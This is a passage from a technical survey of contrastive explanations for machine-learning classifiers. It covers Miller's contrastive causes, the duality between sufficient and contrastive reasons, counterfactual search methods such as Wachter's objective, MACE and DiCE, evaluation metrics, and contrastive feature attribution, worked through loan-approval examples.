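Condition 3 supplies the missing second case, and condition 4 is Miller's version of the Difference Condition. If someone asks why the program answered "bee" rather than "fly", the explanation omits the legs and eyes because they are the same in a fly. The remaining pairs are ⟨stinger, no stinger⟩ and ⟨four wings, two wings⟩. Neither change alone would make the program answer "fly", since a bee without a stinger is "unknown", but both together would.

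Miller also uses this example against Temple. Someone who sees only that the animal has four wings can explain why the label is "bee" rather than "fly" without knowing all the causes of either half. Condition 3 also means that if no intervention could bring about Q, there is no contrastive cause, and the right answer is that Q was impossible. This rules out the absurd claim about Smith and the Thames, at least if the model of Smith's illness has no setting in which the river floods.

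One of Miller's theorems connects the definition with Hitchcock's idea that explaining P rather than Q means explaining P, given that either P or Q. According to the theorem, in a restricted model where exactly one of P and Q must occur, X = x is an actual cause of P exactly when it is the first half of a contrastive cause. The theorem is hard to check against the bee example because Miller does not say how the restricted model handles a stingless insect with four wings. If such insects are impossible, the stinger and the wings can change only together, so they should form one cause instead of the two he lists.

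The definition also admits too many causes when an outcome can come about in many ways. In the lending model, the applicant's one year in the job is an actual cause of the refusal, because with two years the model would have referred the application to an officer. The model would approve a hypothetical applicant with the same account, a debt of 5,000 and two years in the job. Those two years are an actual cause of the approval, because with four years the model would have referred that application too. So ⟨one year, two years⟩ meets Miller's conditions for a cause of refusal rather than approval, even though time in the job doesn't affect which of those two outcomes scores higher. One could repair this by also requiring that putting the actual value back into the hypothetical case undoes Q. Giving the fly a stinger undoes "fly", and restoring the debt of 20,000 undoes the approval, but restoring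 the one year in the job does not.

### Why this here but that there

Miller uses "but" when the question compares two actual cases, as in "Why P here but Q there?" He calls Q a surrogate instead of a foil because it happened. The conditions are nearly the same, except that X = y must be at least a partial cause of Q in the other actual situation, so there is no need to construct a hypothetical one.

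If the question is why the program labelled one picture "bee" and another "fly", the answer is again the stinger and the wings. The two questions get the same answer only because the table has one kind of fly. But a lender approves many kinds of applicant. Someone who asks why the model refused her but approved her neighbour has already chosen the approved case, and the answer can cite only differences between the two. If she asks why it refused her rather than approving her, the explainer has to choose which approved case to compare with hers.

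Miller's second question covers more than Gijsbers's contrasts of parallels, which require different outcomes and a single generalisation that explains both. Miller allows the two situations to involve different models. If a lender has updated its model since last month, two decisions may differ because an equation changed, not because the applicants differ. He also allows the outcomes to be the same, as when an applicant asks why the new model still refuses her. In one of his examples, an old model takes the larger of two inputs and its replacement uses only one of them. The output does not change, and the contrastive cause is the pair of equations.

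### What the person already knows

For Halpern and Pearl, a cause is an explanation only if someone learns something from it. They represent a person's knowledge as the set of situations the person considers possible. In Miller's version, the person must accept that P happened and Q did not. The pair offered as an explanation must be a contrastive cause, though not necessarily a minimal one, in every situation the person considers possible where X = x holds. The pair must also contain nothing unnecessary, and the person must not already know it.

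Suppose the program answers "unknown" for a picture of a spider that has lost a leg. Someone who knows that the animal has eight eyes and no stinger asks why the answer was not "spider". The contrastive explanation is ⟨seven legs, eight legs⟩. Miller considers this more informative than the ordinary explanation, "seven legs", because it includes the number of legs required for the answer "spider". But his basic definition assumes that the person knows the program's equations, so they could have worked out that number themselves.

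Loan applicants are usually in the opposite position, since they know their own debts but not the model. If the lender also gives an applicant its formulas, she considers only one situation possible, and by Miller's definition no contrastive explanation can be given to her, even if she would struggle to find the difference between refusal and approval. Miller accepts the same result for a planning program, saying that an agent who can infer the answer needs no explanation. The definition is therefore a poor guide to how a foil helps someone who has the information but cannot process it. For people who don't know the model, Miller has a more general definition in which an explanation can include a statement about the equations. For an applicant who hasn't seen the formulas, that statement would be most of the explanation.

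### Sufficient reasons and contrastive reasons

In logic, a classifier is a function from feature values to outcomes. A sufficient reason for an input's output is a minimal set of features whose values in that input guarantee the output, whatever values the other features take. A contrastive reason is a minimal set of features that can be changed to alter the output while all the other features stay the same. A set is minimal if removing any one feature would stop it from working, so two minimal sets can differ in size. Much of the literature calls sufficient reasons "abductive explanations" and contrastive reasons "contrastive explanations".

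Suppose a lender approves applicants who have a steady income (A) and either savings (B) or a guarantor (C). It refuses someone who has none of the three. The lack of a steady income guarantees refusal by itself, so {A} is a sufficient reason. The lack of both savings and a guarantor also guarantees it, so {B, C} is another. No single change would bring approval, but gaining a steady income and savings would, as would gaining a steady income and a guarantor. The contrastive reasons are therefore {A, B} and {A, C}.

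*On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, later published as *From Contrastive to Abductive Explanations and Back Again*, proves that each of these families determines the other. A hitting set of a family shares at least one member with every set in the family, and it is minimal if removing any member stops it from being a hitting set. The contrastive reasons are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the sufficient reasons, and vice versa. In the example, a set that hits both {A} and {B, C} must contain A and at least one of B and C, so the minimal hitting sets are {A, B} and {A, C}. A alone hits both of those, and a set without A needs both B and C, so their minimal hitting sets are {A} and {B, C}.

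The paper derives the theorem from Raymond Reiter's 1987 theory of diagnosis, but the idea behind it is simple. If a change leaves some sufficient reason intact, the output stays the same, so any change that alters the output must change at least one feature in every sufficient reason. Conversely, if a set of features includes at least one from every sufficient reason, the features outside the set contain no complete sufficient reason. Those outside features therefore do not fix the output, so some change to the features in the set will alter the output.

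*On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (Darwiche and Ji, 2022) derives both families from a single formula, called the complete reason for the decision. In this example, the formula is "no income, or neither savings nor a guarantor". The alternatives joined by "or" are the sufficient reasons. The formula can also be written as "(no income or no savings) and (no income or no guarantor)", where the two clauses joined by "and" are the contrastive reasons.

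With two outcomes, then, someone who has all the sufficient reasons for a refusal can work out all the contrastive reasons without consulting the model again. Adding "rather than approved" to "why refused?" only calls for a different arrangement of the same information. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) reports that a feature belongs to some sufficient reason exactly when it belongs to some contrastive reason, so the same features remain relevant.

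The arrangement can still matter a great deal. Darwiche and Ji describe a classifier that admits an applicant, Luna, to an academic programme. She passed the entrance exam, has good grades and work experience, has applied before, and comes from a rich hometown. Her hometown is in all four sufficient reasons for admitting her, but one has to compare them to notice this. The hometown also appears by itself as a contrastive reason, which means that the classifier would have rejected Luna if her hometown alone had been different. Darwiche and Ji therefore call the decision biased.

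The equivalence also holds only between complete families, which are often too large to give to anyone. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* reports experiments with models that combined 50 small decision trees per class. On a dataset of German credit applicants, each decision had on average about 59 sufficient reasons and 67 contrastive reasons, so a person who receives only one depends heavily on how it was selected. Across the six datasets, the contrastive reasons tended to be smaller and were often single features. They can also be much easier to compute. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) shows that, for a single decision tree with yes-or-no features, they can all be found in time polynomial in the size of the tree, which is not true of sufficient reasons.

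Neither family includes the new values that would alter the output. If {debt} is a contrastive reason, some other level of debt would have led to a different decision, but the applicant doesn't learn which. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) therefore defines a stronger kind of explanation, which lists the features to change, with their new values, and the features to keep. Any input that fits the list must get a different output, whatever its remaining features are. In the paper's example, a classifier with three features returns 1 if the first two are both 1 or if the third is 1. The actual input is (1, 0, 0), so the output is 0. Changing the second feature to 1 and keeping the first guarantees an output of 1, whatever the third is. The extra information comes from describing a changed input, not from naming an alternative outcome, since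 the definition asks only for some output other than the actual one.

### How P drops out

The ordinary definition of a contrastive reason mentions no foil, even when there are three or more outcomes. In *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026), the question is why the input did not get a different class. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* distinguishes these basic contrastive explanations from targeted ones, where the change must produce a particular outcome Q. To find a targeted reason, one first lets every feature vary, so that Q is possible, and then fixes the features at their actual values one at a time, skipping any that would make Q impossible. The features still free at the end are the targeted reason. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2021), in *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists*, also remark that adapting the definition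 to a specific class is simple.

*On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* says that the duality theorem covers only the basic kind. This is true if the other family must consist of sufficient reasons for P, but targeted reasons have their own dual family, which shows which question they answer. None of these papers makes the following argument, although Darwiche and Ji come close when they derive explanations aimed at one class from the reason why the input is not in that class.

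1. A model gives an input the outcome P, and someone asks why it did not give Q.
2. Merge every outcome except Q into "not Q", as in the earlier example with three disease types. The input now gets "not Q".
3. A change alters this new output exactly when it makes the original model return Q. So the contrastive reasons in the merged model are the targeted reasons in the original one.
4. The duality theorem applies to the merged model. The targeted reasons are therefore the minimal hitting sets of the sufficient reasons for "not Q".
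5. Nothing after the merging depends on which of the other outcomes P was.

The earlier lender illustrates this if it adds a third outcome, referral. It now refuses everyone without a steady income, refers people who have a steady income but neither savings nor a guarantor, and approves the rest. The applicant still has no steady income, savings or guarantor.

| Question | Sufficient reasons | Contrastive reasons |
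|---|---|---|
| Why refused? | {A} | {A} |
| Why not approved? | {A}, {B, C} | {A, B}, {A, C} |
| Why not referred? | {A} | {A} |

The lender never approves an applicant who has neither savings nor a guarantor, but it no longer always refuses one, because it refers those with an income. Now suppose the lender swaps refusal and referral, so that it refers people without an income and refuses those who have only an income. The applicant's question becomes "why referred rather than approved?", but the targeted reasons are still {A, B} and {A, C}, because they explain why the lender did not approve the application, whatever it did instead.

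These sets are odd answers to "why refused rather than approved?", because savings play no part in the refusal in the original three-outcome model, though an applicant who only wants a loan may not mind. Lewis and Lipton would both exclude them, since both require a cause of P. So would Miller's first condition, which leaves ⟨no income, income⟩ as the only contrastive cause among the three features. That pair identifies a cause of the refusal, but changing it does not lead to approval, because an applicant who gains only an income gets a referral. This is a counterexample to Miller's theorem that Q results from making all the changes in all the contrastive causes that are compatible with one another. The proof assumes that any further change needed for Q would also belong to a contrastive cause, but it does not establish that the feature being changed helped to cause P.

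One can cite only what helped to bring about P, or everything that hindered Q. When there are three possible outcomes, these lists may differ.

### Formulas for P and formulas for Q

Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues (2025), in *Why this and not that?*, include both lists and look for the pair that has most in common. For a question about a single case, their answer has three formulas, one for the actual case, one for the alternative, and one shared by both.

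1. The actual case satisfies its own formula and the shared one, and these together guarantee P and not Q.
2. The alternative's formula and the shared one can be true together, and they guarantee Q and not P.
3. The three formulas are as short as possible in total. Among equally short answers, the shared formula is as long as possible.

In one example, a classifier calls a bird a pelican if it has a pouch under its beak. It calls a bird a seagull if it has no pouch, is small, and has either a grey wing or both a white body and webbed feet. A large white bird with a pouch, webbed feet and no grey wing is therefore a pelican. The answer to "why a pelican and not a seagull?" is that it has a pouch, whereas a small bird with no pouch and a grey wing would have been a seagull. The shared formula is empty. Turning this bird into a seagull would take fewer changes if its wing stayed the same, but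 the reason for "seagull" would then be longer, because it would have to mention the white body and the webbed feet.

Geibinger and colleagues also define a version that does look for the fewest changes. In this version, the actual case's formula and the shared one must together describe the case completely. A complete description guarantees P, because P is what the classifier returned for that input, so the requirement to give a reason for P excludes nothing. They prove that the answer amounts to changing the fewest features needed to get Q and not P. In a classifier that returns one class at a time, Q already excludes P, so P has no effect on the answer, just as it has none in targeted reasons.

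P does matter in the version that looks for short reasons. Suppose the lender changes its rules again, and now refuses only people who lack all three features and refers anyone else it does not approve. The targeted reasons for the original applicant stay the ​same because the rule for approval has not changed. But the reason for the refusal changes from the lack of an income to the lack of an income, savings and a guarantor, so the answer must include all three.

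The drawback is that the reason must establish P against every other outcome, including those that nobody asked about. Geibinger and colleagues trained a small decision tree to sort irises into three species and asked why it classified one flower as versicolor and not virginica. The answer is that its petals are between 2.45 and 4.75 cm long and at most 1.65 cm wide, whereas wider petals of the same length would have made it a virginica. (According to the paper's commentary, the length would have to change, but in its formulas it is the width.) The lower limit on length excludes the third species, setosa, so it is of no use to someone who already knows that the flower is either a versicolor or a virginica. Finding the shortest formulas is also hard. For the versions analysed in the paper, the problem belongs to a class that computer scientists believe to be harder than NP, and the case studies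 used trees only three or four levels deep.

Geibinger and colleagues define another problem that involves only P and Q, which is to find a minimal separator, the shortest formula that is true of every case of P and no case of Q. For the lender that refuses everyone without an income, "no steady income" separates refused applicants from approved ones, and "neither savings nor a guarantor" separates referred applicants from approved ones. The formula changes with the fact as well as the foil, as "rather than" seems to require. However, it compares all cases of the two outcomes, not what would change the outcome for one applicant. A refused applicant who gets a steady income but still has neither savings nor a guarantor won't get the loan.

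## Counterfactual explanations and the methods that find them

A minimal separator describes every refused applicant at once, whereas a counterfactual explanation changes one applicant's record. Wachter and colleagues think the change should ideally be as small as possible, so that the new record describes the closest possible world in which the model returns the other score. The phrase "closest possible world" comes from philosophical work on counterfactual statements, but the explanation describes only how the model behaves. For example, if a model gives people higher trustworthiness scores because they are Capricorns, a different star sign would lower their scores, even though star signs have nothing to do with trustworthiness.

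### Wachter's objective

To find a changed input, Wachter and colleagues reverse the training process, holding the model's weights fixed and adjusting the input. Given an actual input x and a desired score y′, they look for the changed input x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the model's score for the changed input, so the first term penalizes missing the desired score y′. The second term is the distance between the original and changed inputs, which penalizes large changes. The number λ sets the weight of the first penalty. In practice, one solves for x′ with a small λ, then repeats with larger values until the score is close enough to y′.

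In the lending model, let f be approval's lead over the higher of the other two scores. The applicant scores 7 for approval and 10 for refusal, so f is −3. The target is a tie, y′ = 0, and distance is the sum of the changes in the model's own units, with one year and 10,000 of debt each counting as 1. Near this applicant only the debt affects the lead, which is 3 − 3d, where d is the debt in units of 10,000. The best value of d for a given λ is 1 + 1/(18λ), unless λ is below 1/18, when leaving the debt unchanged is best. With λ at 1/9, 1 and 10, the debt is 15,000, about 10,560 and about 10,060.

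The model still rejects all three. The debt approaches 10,000 but never falls below it, because the squared penalty almost vanishes near the target while each further change adds as much to the distance term as before. A higher target solves this. With a desired lead of 0.3 and λ = 1, the debt falls to about 9,560 and the model approves. Wachter and colleagues' own results also miss their target slightly. They looked for changes that would give women in a diabetes dataset a risk score of 0.5, but the changed inputs they print score 0.51. Users of the method should therefore run the model on the result to check that it is valid, meaning that it produces the intended output.

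In *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026) give a stricter definition, which they call the classic one. Under this definition, a counterfactual is the lowest-cost change that makes the model return the desired outcome.

### What counts as the closest input

Under the stricter definition, the closest approved version of the applicant differs only in having a debt of just under 10,000, and is at a distance of just over 1. A targeted search for approval finds this input. An untargeted search accepts any outcome other than the actual one, and here it finds a closer input. Raising the time in the job from one year to just over 1.5 years puts referral ahead of refusal, at a distance of just over 0.5. If the applicant wanted to know why the model refused the loan rather than approving it, this explanation would be true but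 would not answer the question, because it shows how to get a referral.

These distances depend on the units. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each feature's change by its median absolute deviation (MAD), which measures how much the feature usually varies:

MAD_k = the median, over all cases in the data, of |feature k − its median|

d(x, x′) = Σ_k |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k

A change in a feature that varies widely then counts for less, and a few extreme cases have little effect on the scale. Suppose the MAD is 30,000 for debt and one year for time in the job. Lowering the debt by 10,000 now adds 1/3 to the distance, while the extra half-year adds 1/2, so approval becomes the nearest other outcome. In an untargeted search, the scaling of the features can therefore determine which foil the explanation addresses.

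Minimizing the sum of absolute changes also tends to leave most features unchanged. Suppose two features affect the score equally and the input needs one unit of change in total. Splitting the change evenly gives the same sum as changing only one feature, and if one feature is even slightly more effective, changing only that one gives the smallest sum. With squared changes, an even split gives 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, compared with 1 for changing a single feature, so minimizing the sum spreads the change across both.

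Wachter and colleagues show how the choice of distance measure matters, using a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. They looked for inputs that would give an average prediction. Race is coded as 0 or 1, but the search produced values such as 0.3 and −1.0, so they ran it once with race fixed at 0 and once with race fixed at 1, and kept the closer result. With plain squared distance, this procedure changed one student's grade average from 2.7 to 8.4, because grade averages cover a much narrower range than exam scores, so even a large change for a grade average adds little to the distance. With the MAD-scaled distance, only the exam scores changed, along with race for the black students.

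### Gradients and solvers

Gradient search is still very popular, according to Artelt and colleagues. A gradient measures how fast the objective changes as each feature changes, and the search repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that lowers the objective fastest. This suits neural networks, whose scores change smoothly, but not decision trees, whose scores jump. The search can also stop at an input that is better than its immediate neighbours but far from the best. Wachter and colleagues therefore start from several random points and keep the best result. Even then, a closer input may exist, and a failed search does not prove that the desired outcome is impossible.

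Wachter's method still performs well in some respects. *CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) compares 14 methods on shared datasets and models. On tasks where the model predicts a number, Wachter's method was about as accurate as a later one based on Bayesian optimisation and nearly nine times as fast. It also produced more plausible inputs, meaning inputs that more closely resemble cases in the data.

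In *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018) obtain the missing proof for models that decide by a weighted sum. For each feature that a person could change, they list the permitted changes and the cost of each. An integer program, which is an optimisation problem with whole-number variables, then selects at most one change per feature so that the weighted changes make up the shortfall in the score at the lowest total cost. In their experiments, a standard solver took less than 0.1 seconds to find the lowest-cost set of changes or prove that no permitted change would work. The method can also list alternatives. In a hypothetical example, someone denied credit could reduce their credit cards from five to three, cut a debt from $3,250 to $1,000, or open both a savings account and a retirement account.

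Ustun and colleagues assume two outcomes. For the lending model, one could add a second constraint requiring approval to outscore both referral and refusal.

*Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions* (Karimi, Barthe and colleagues, 2019) extends exact search to nonlinear models, including random forests and neural networks. Its method, MACE, translates the model and the distance into logical formulas. A solver checks whether any input within a distance δ of the actual input gets the other outcome, and a binary search over δ narrows down the distance to the closest such input. Suppose applicants can be at most 4 apart and the target is approval. The solver finds an approved input within a distance of 2, proves that there is none within 1, and finds one within 1.5. The closest approved input is therefore between 1 and 1.5 away, and nine checks in all determine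 its distance to within 0.01.

Karimi and colleagues report that MACE always found a counterfactual explanation, and that its changed inputs were significantly closer to the original inputs than those of earlier methods. They call it model-agnostic because it works for many kinds of model. But it needs the whole model as a program, so someone who can only submit inputs and see the outputs cannot use it.

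According to the review by Artelt and colleagues, an exact search for the closest input with the desired outcome takes polynomial time for linear models and single decision trees. The problem is NP-complete for networks of ReLU units, which output zero whenever their weighted sum is negative, and for combinations of several linear models or several networks. A method that solves every case quickly is therefore unlikely to exist for these models. For classifiers that copy the label of the most similar past cases, when the features are numerical, the problem takes polynomial time if distance is measured in a straight line but is NP-complete if it is measured as the sum of absolute changes.

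Accepting an input that is only close to the best does not help in the worst case. Artelt and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a value of Wachter's objective within even an exponentially large factor of the best one. Their proof applies to yes-or-no features in ReLU networks with one hidden layer, sums of decision trees, and nearest-neighbour models. These results concern the hardest cases, and inexact methods often give useful explanations, according to the review. For numerical features such as income and debt, the question is still largely open.

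### Starting from real cases

Some methods look up a changed input instead of computing it. The simplest returns the most similar past case to which the model gives the desired outcome. That input is valid, and it is plausible because it occurred. But it may differ from the applicant's record in ways that don't affect the model's decision. Suppose the most similar approved applicant has had an account for five years, owes 5,000 and has been in the job for one year. The distance between the two records is 3.5, and 2 of that comes from the age of the account, even though the account's age adds the same amount to all three scores and so cannot affect the decision.

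Keane and Smyth (2020), in *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them*, reduce this problem by looking for pairs of past cases that have different outcomes but differ in at most two features. They find a pair that resembles the new case and copy the difference onto it. The approved applicant would be part of such a pair if the lender had refused someone who also had a five-year account and one year in the job but had a debt of 18,000. The two would differ only in debt. Giving our applicant the lower debt of 5,000 leads to approval at a distance of 1.5. One has to run the model again to check that the copied change works for the new case, and try other neighbours if it doesn't.

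FACE, which Poyiadzi and colleagues introduced in 2020, finds a path through the data by linking each case to similar ones. It gives links through sparse regions a high weight or removes them, then takes the route with the lowest total weight from the person's record to a case that the model confidently assigns to the desired outcome. The steps along this route are realistic, but its end can be far from the start. In *FCA-Guided Counterfactual Explanations for Multi-Modal Breast Cancer Diagnosis* (2026), FACE always produced valid results but changed far more features than the paper's own method. Furman and colleagues similarly found that the method they attribute to Keane and Smyth stayed closest to the data but moved much further from the original input than the other methods.

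Van Looveren and Klaise's prototype method searches by gradient, with an extra term in the objective that draws the changed input towards a prototype. A prototype is a typical example of an outcome, such as the average of similar past cases after a neural network has compressed them into a short code. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026), Liedeker, Ell and colleagues used this method to explain tree ensembles. It gave valid results for 755 of 1,625 mushrooms, 211 of 423 people in a dataset on obesity, and 25 of 60 people in a dataset on heart disease. Furman and colleagues report much higher validity for most methods, but they tested linear models and neural networks, which are easier to search by gradient. The prototype method was also the slowest in their comparison, at 474 seconds on average.

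### Several answers at once

A single counterfactual explanation may cite a feature that the person can't change, so Wachter and colleagues recommended giving several. DiCE, a method by Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2020), searches for several at once. Its objective adds a reward for diversity to the usual penalties for missing the target and for distance from the original input. The reward is the determinant of a matrix of similarities between the counterfactuals, where two counterfactuals at distance r from each other have similarity s = 1/(1 + r). For two counterfactuals, the determinant is 1 − s², which is 0 if they are identical and approaches 1 as they move apart.

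This can reward changes that have no effect on the decision. An applicant needs a debt below 10,000 for approval, so two approved inputs might both have a debt of 9,500 but account ages of three and five years. They are 2 apart, so s is 1/3 and the reward is 8/9. Yet both contain the same useful information, and the second also wrongly suggests that account age matters. Furman and colleagues compared methods on individual classifications and found that DiCE changed the fewest features, so such unnecessary changes are evidently not typical of its results, although they measured individual changed inputs rather than the variety within a set.

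### Images and text

For a photograph, the closest input with a different output is often useless, because tiny changes to many pixels can alter the output without visibly changing the image. Methods for images therefore usually search among images that a generative model can produce. *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2022) uses a model trained to remove noise from pictures. The method adds noise to the original image and then removes it step by step. At each step, the classifier's gradient moves the image towards the desired class, while a distance penalty keeps it close to the original.

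The changed image looks realistic, but part of the change may come from the generator. If smiling faces in its training data usually have raised cheeks, the generator may raise the cheeks even if the classifier responds only to the mouth. Generators also work for tabular data. In the comparison by Furman and colleagues, two such methods, PPCEF and CCHVAE, had near-perfect validity and high plausibility.

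Text poses a different difficulty because one word cannot be changed gradually into another. MiCE, by Ross, Marasović and Peters (2021), first trains a language model to fill gaps in texts so that they fit a given label. To explain a prediction, it removes the words to which the classifier's output is most sensitive and has the language model fill the gaps to fit the desired label. It uses a binary search over the share of words removed to look for the smallest edit that produces this label. The edits tend to be fluent, but a smaller one may exist, since the language model tries only a few of the possible replacements.

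### Features that are absent

*Explanations Based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) divides an explanation into what is present and what is absent. Its example is a patient with a cough, a cold and a fever, but no chills or sputum. The symptoms that are present fit both flu and pneumonia, and the absence of chills and sputum points to flu. A pertinent positive is a minimal set of present features that would produce the same output if everything else were blank. A pertinent negative is a minimal set of absent features that would change the output if added.

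Suppose a bank's model flags a payment if it is large and the customer has not confirmed it. For such a payment, the size is the pertinent positive and a confirmation is the pertinent negative. The size alone is not a sufficient reason in the logical sense, because the model doesn't flag a large payment that the customer has confirmed. The pertinent negative adds the missing condition that the customer has not confirmed the payment.

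Pertinent negatives are a restricted kind of counterfactual explanation because they only allow additions. Defining an addition requires a value that means "absent". In a picture of a white digit on a black background, a black pixel can be that value, but a person's age has no obvious blank value. If zero means absent in the lending model, a pertinent negative can increase the debt but not reduce it, so it can never lead to approval. The applicant would learn only that another half-year in the job would have led to a referral.

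### Whether the method names a foil

How a method finds the changed input does not determine whether the method has a foil. The table shows which results each method accepts and how this affects the refused applicant when the model has three possible outcomes.

| Method | Outcome that the search accepts | In the lending model |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient search by Wachter and colleagues | A named score | Approval, if its lead is the score |
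| Integer program by Ustun and colleagues | The desired one of two outcomes | Approval, with an added constraint |
| MACE | The opposite of the actual outcome | Someone must choose between "approved" and "not refused" |
| FACE, DiCE and MiCE | A named outcome | Approval |
| Prototypes | The outcome with the nearest prototype, unless the user names one | Referral or approval |
| Pertinent negatives | Any other outcome | Referral |

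General definitions are just as divided. Artelt and colleagues require a particular outcome, even when the classifier has more than two possible outcomes. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, require only that the outcome be different. A query in their framework consists of the possible features and classes, the classifier and the input, so it does not specify a foil. In their example, a classifier recommends the cinema on a freezing day for a friend who likes reading. It would recommend the beach if the day were hot, and the mountains if the friend liked skiing. Both changes count as explanations of the recommendation, but the foil is the beach in the first and the mountains in the second.

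Amgoud and Cooper also prove that some desirable properties are incompatible. No method can always return an explanation that consists only of new feature values and guarantees a different outcome whatever the other features are. For example, liking skiing changes the recommendation on a freezing day, but on a mild day the recommendation would still be the cinema. They find that nearly all existing methods give up the guarantee and return changes that work for one particular input. The stronger explanations that Ignatiev and colleagues define avoid the conflict because they list features to keep as well as new values.

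### Measures of quality

Researchers mostly compare methods by five measures. Definitions vary, but the following are typical, with q standing for the desired outcome:

- **Validity** is the share of changed inputs that get the desired outcome: (1/n) Σ_i 1[f(x′_i) = q], where the bracket counts 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 if not. An untargeted version counts every input for which f(x′_i) ≠ f(x_i).
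- **Proximity** is the distance between the actual and the changed input, such as Σ_k |x_k − x′_k| / s_k, where s_k is the scale of feature k.
- **Sparsity** is the number of features that change: Σ_k 1[x_k ≠ x′_k]. *FlowCF* (2026) divides it by the number of features, separately for numbers and categories.
- **Plausibility** is how well the changed input fits the data. Furman and colleagues use log p(x′ | q), where p is an estimate of how common such inputs are among those with the desired outcome. Liedeker and colleagues use the average distance to the five nearest training cases.
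- **Diversity** is the average distance between the changed inputs in a set of m: 2/(m(m − 1)) Σ_{i<j} d(x′_i, x′_j).

The names of these measures can be misleading. A *lower* sparsity score usually means a sparser explanation, and Liedeker and colleagues use "diversity" to mean how unrelated the changed features are to one another within a single changed input. Doing well on these measures doesn't necessarily mean that people will prefer an explanation.

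Proximity and plausibility often conflict. Suppose the approved applicant with the five-year account and the debt of 5,000 is the only approved case on file, and we measure plausibility by distance to that case. The closest approved input, with a debt of just under 10,000, is about 1 away from our applicant and about 2.5 away from the past case. The past case is 3.5 away from our applicant and 0 from itself. For every approved input between these two, the distances add up to 3.5, so any gain in plausibility is an equal loss in proximity.

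Experiments show the same conflict between proximity and plausibility. For heart recordings, *Towards plausibility in time series counterfactual explanations* (2026) reports that its own method always produced valid counterfactuals and an earlier method did so 97 per cent of the time. The earlier method's changes were about a sixth as large (0.245 against 1.446), but its results were much less plausible (0.302 against 0.016, where lower is better). *PAR* (2026) likewise finds that greater plausibility often reduces proximity. The trade-off is not strict between methods, since a poor method can do badly on both. In the comparison by Furman and colleagues, PPCEF and CCHVAE were among the closest as well as the most plausible. Diversity can also conflict with plausibility. *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025),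 which compares eight algorithms on 140 datasets, finds this conflict especially where features depend on one another, because some combinations of their values are implausible.

Some apparent conflicts come from the way researchers calculate averages. In the breast-cancer comparison, DiCE had excellent proximity but was valid in only a third of cases. Its failed results stayed close to the original because they barely changed it. The paper corrects for this by multiplying proximity by validity, which reduces DiCE's score from 0.917 to 0.305. *FlowCF* and *Multi-SpaCE* (2025), which studies time series, instead measure proximity on valid results only. This can still overrate a method that succeeds only for people already near the boundary. A fairer comparison would use only the cases in which every method succeeds.

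*Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) observes that new methods generally do better than earlier ones on the measures their designers chose, often because the methods' objectives include those measures. Even very similar methods can change different features of the same input. When Furman and colleagues tested all 14 methods under the same conditions, none was best on everything.

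The benchmark includes datasets with three and ten classes, but uses only one selected pair of classes from each. This makes the results easier to compare, and it also excludes any third outcome, so the benchmark cannot show which methods would have given the loan applicant a counterfactual that leads to a referral.

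## Crediting features for one output over another

A changed input shows an applicant at what point the outcome would change, but not how much each feature of the actual application contributed to the refusal. Feature attribution measures these contributions, but usually for a single score. Contrastive attribution takes the fact's score minus the foil's score and divides that difference among the features.

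In the lending model, refusal's lead over approval is (2a + 2d) − (2a − d + 3) = 3d − 3, and its lead over referral is 1.5 − j. With a baseline of zero for every feature, the applicant's credits are:

| Quantity to explain | Account age | Debt | Time in job | Constant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal score | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Refusal minus approval | 0 | 6 | 0 | −3 | 3 |
| Refusal minus referral | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

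The ordinary attribution in the first row gives the most credit to account age, which cancels in every comparison and so cannot affect any decision. It gives none to time in the job, the only feature that affects the choice between refusal and referral.

### Why a single score is a poor thing to explain

Most neural classifiers turn their scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total:

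p_k = exp(s_k) / Σ_i exp(s_i)

Dividing the probability of P by the probability of Q cancels the total, so

ln(p_P / p_Q) = s_P − s_Q

The left side is the log odds of P against Q, which a contrastive attribution divides among the features. If the lending model used a softmax, the applicant's probabilities would be about 60 per cent for refusal, 37 per cent for referral and 3 per cent for approval. Refusal would be about 20 (e³) times as probable as approval, whatever the score for referral.

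Adding the same quantity to all three scores leaves every probability unchanged, even if the quantity depends on the applicant, because it multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax by the same factor. But it does change the attribution of a single score. Subtracting 2a from every score removes all the credit for account age. Adding 5j to every score gives time in the job 5 points, more than the 4 for debt. The differences between scores stay the same in all these versions of the model.

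*Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) uses this fact to show that the gradients of a network's scores can take any form without affecting its performance. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the problem on an image classifier. The altered classifier's scores depend strongly on one corner of an internal layer, which changes the heatmap of important regions but none of the probabilities. The scores are real quantities inside the network, and the refusal formula does contain the 6 points for account age, but crediting features for a score explains that score and not the decision.

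Attributing the probability of P instead of its score avoids the problem, because probabilities don't change when all the scores shift together. This is already a kind of contrast, as *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"* (2025) points out. For a small change in the input,

change in ln p_P = Σ_k p_k · (change in s_P − change in s_k)

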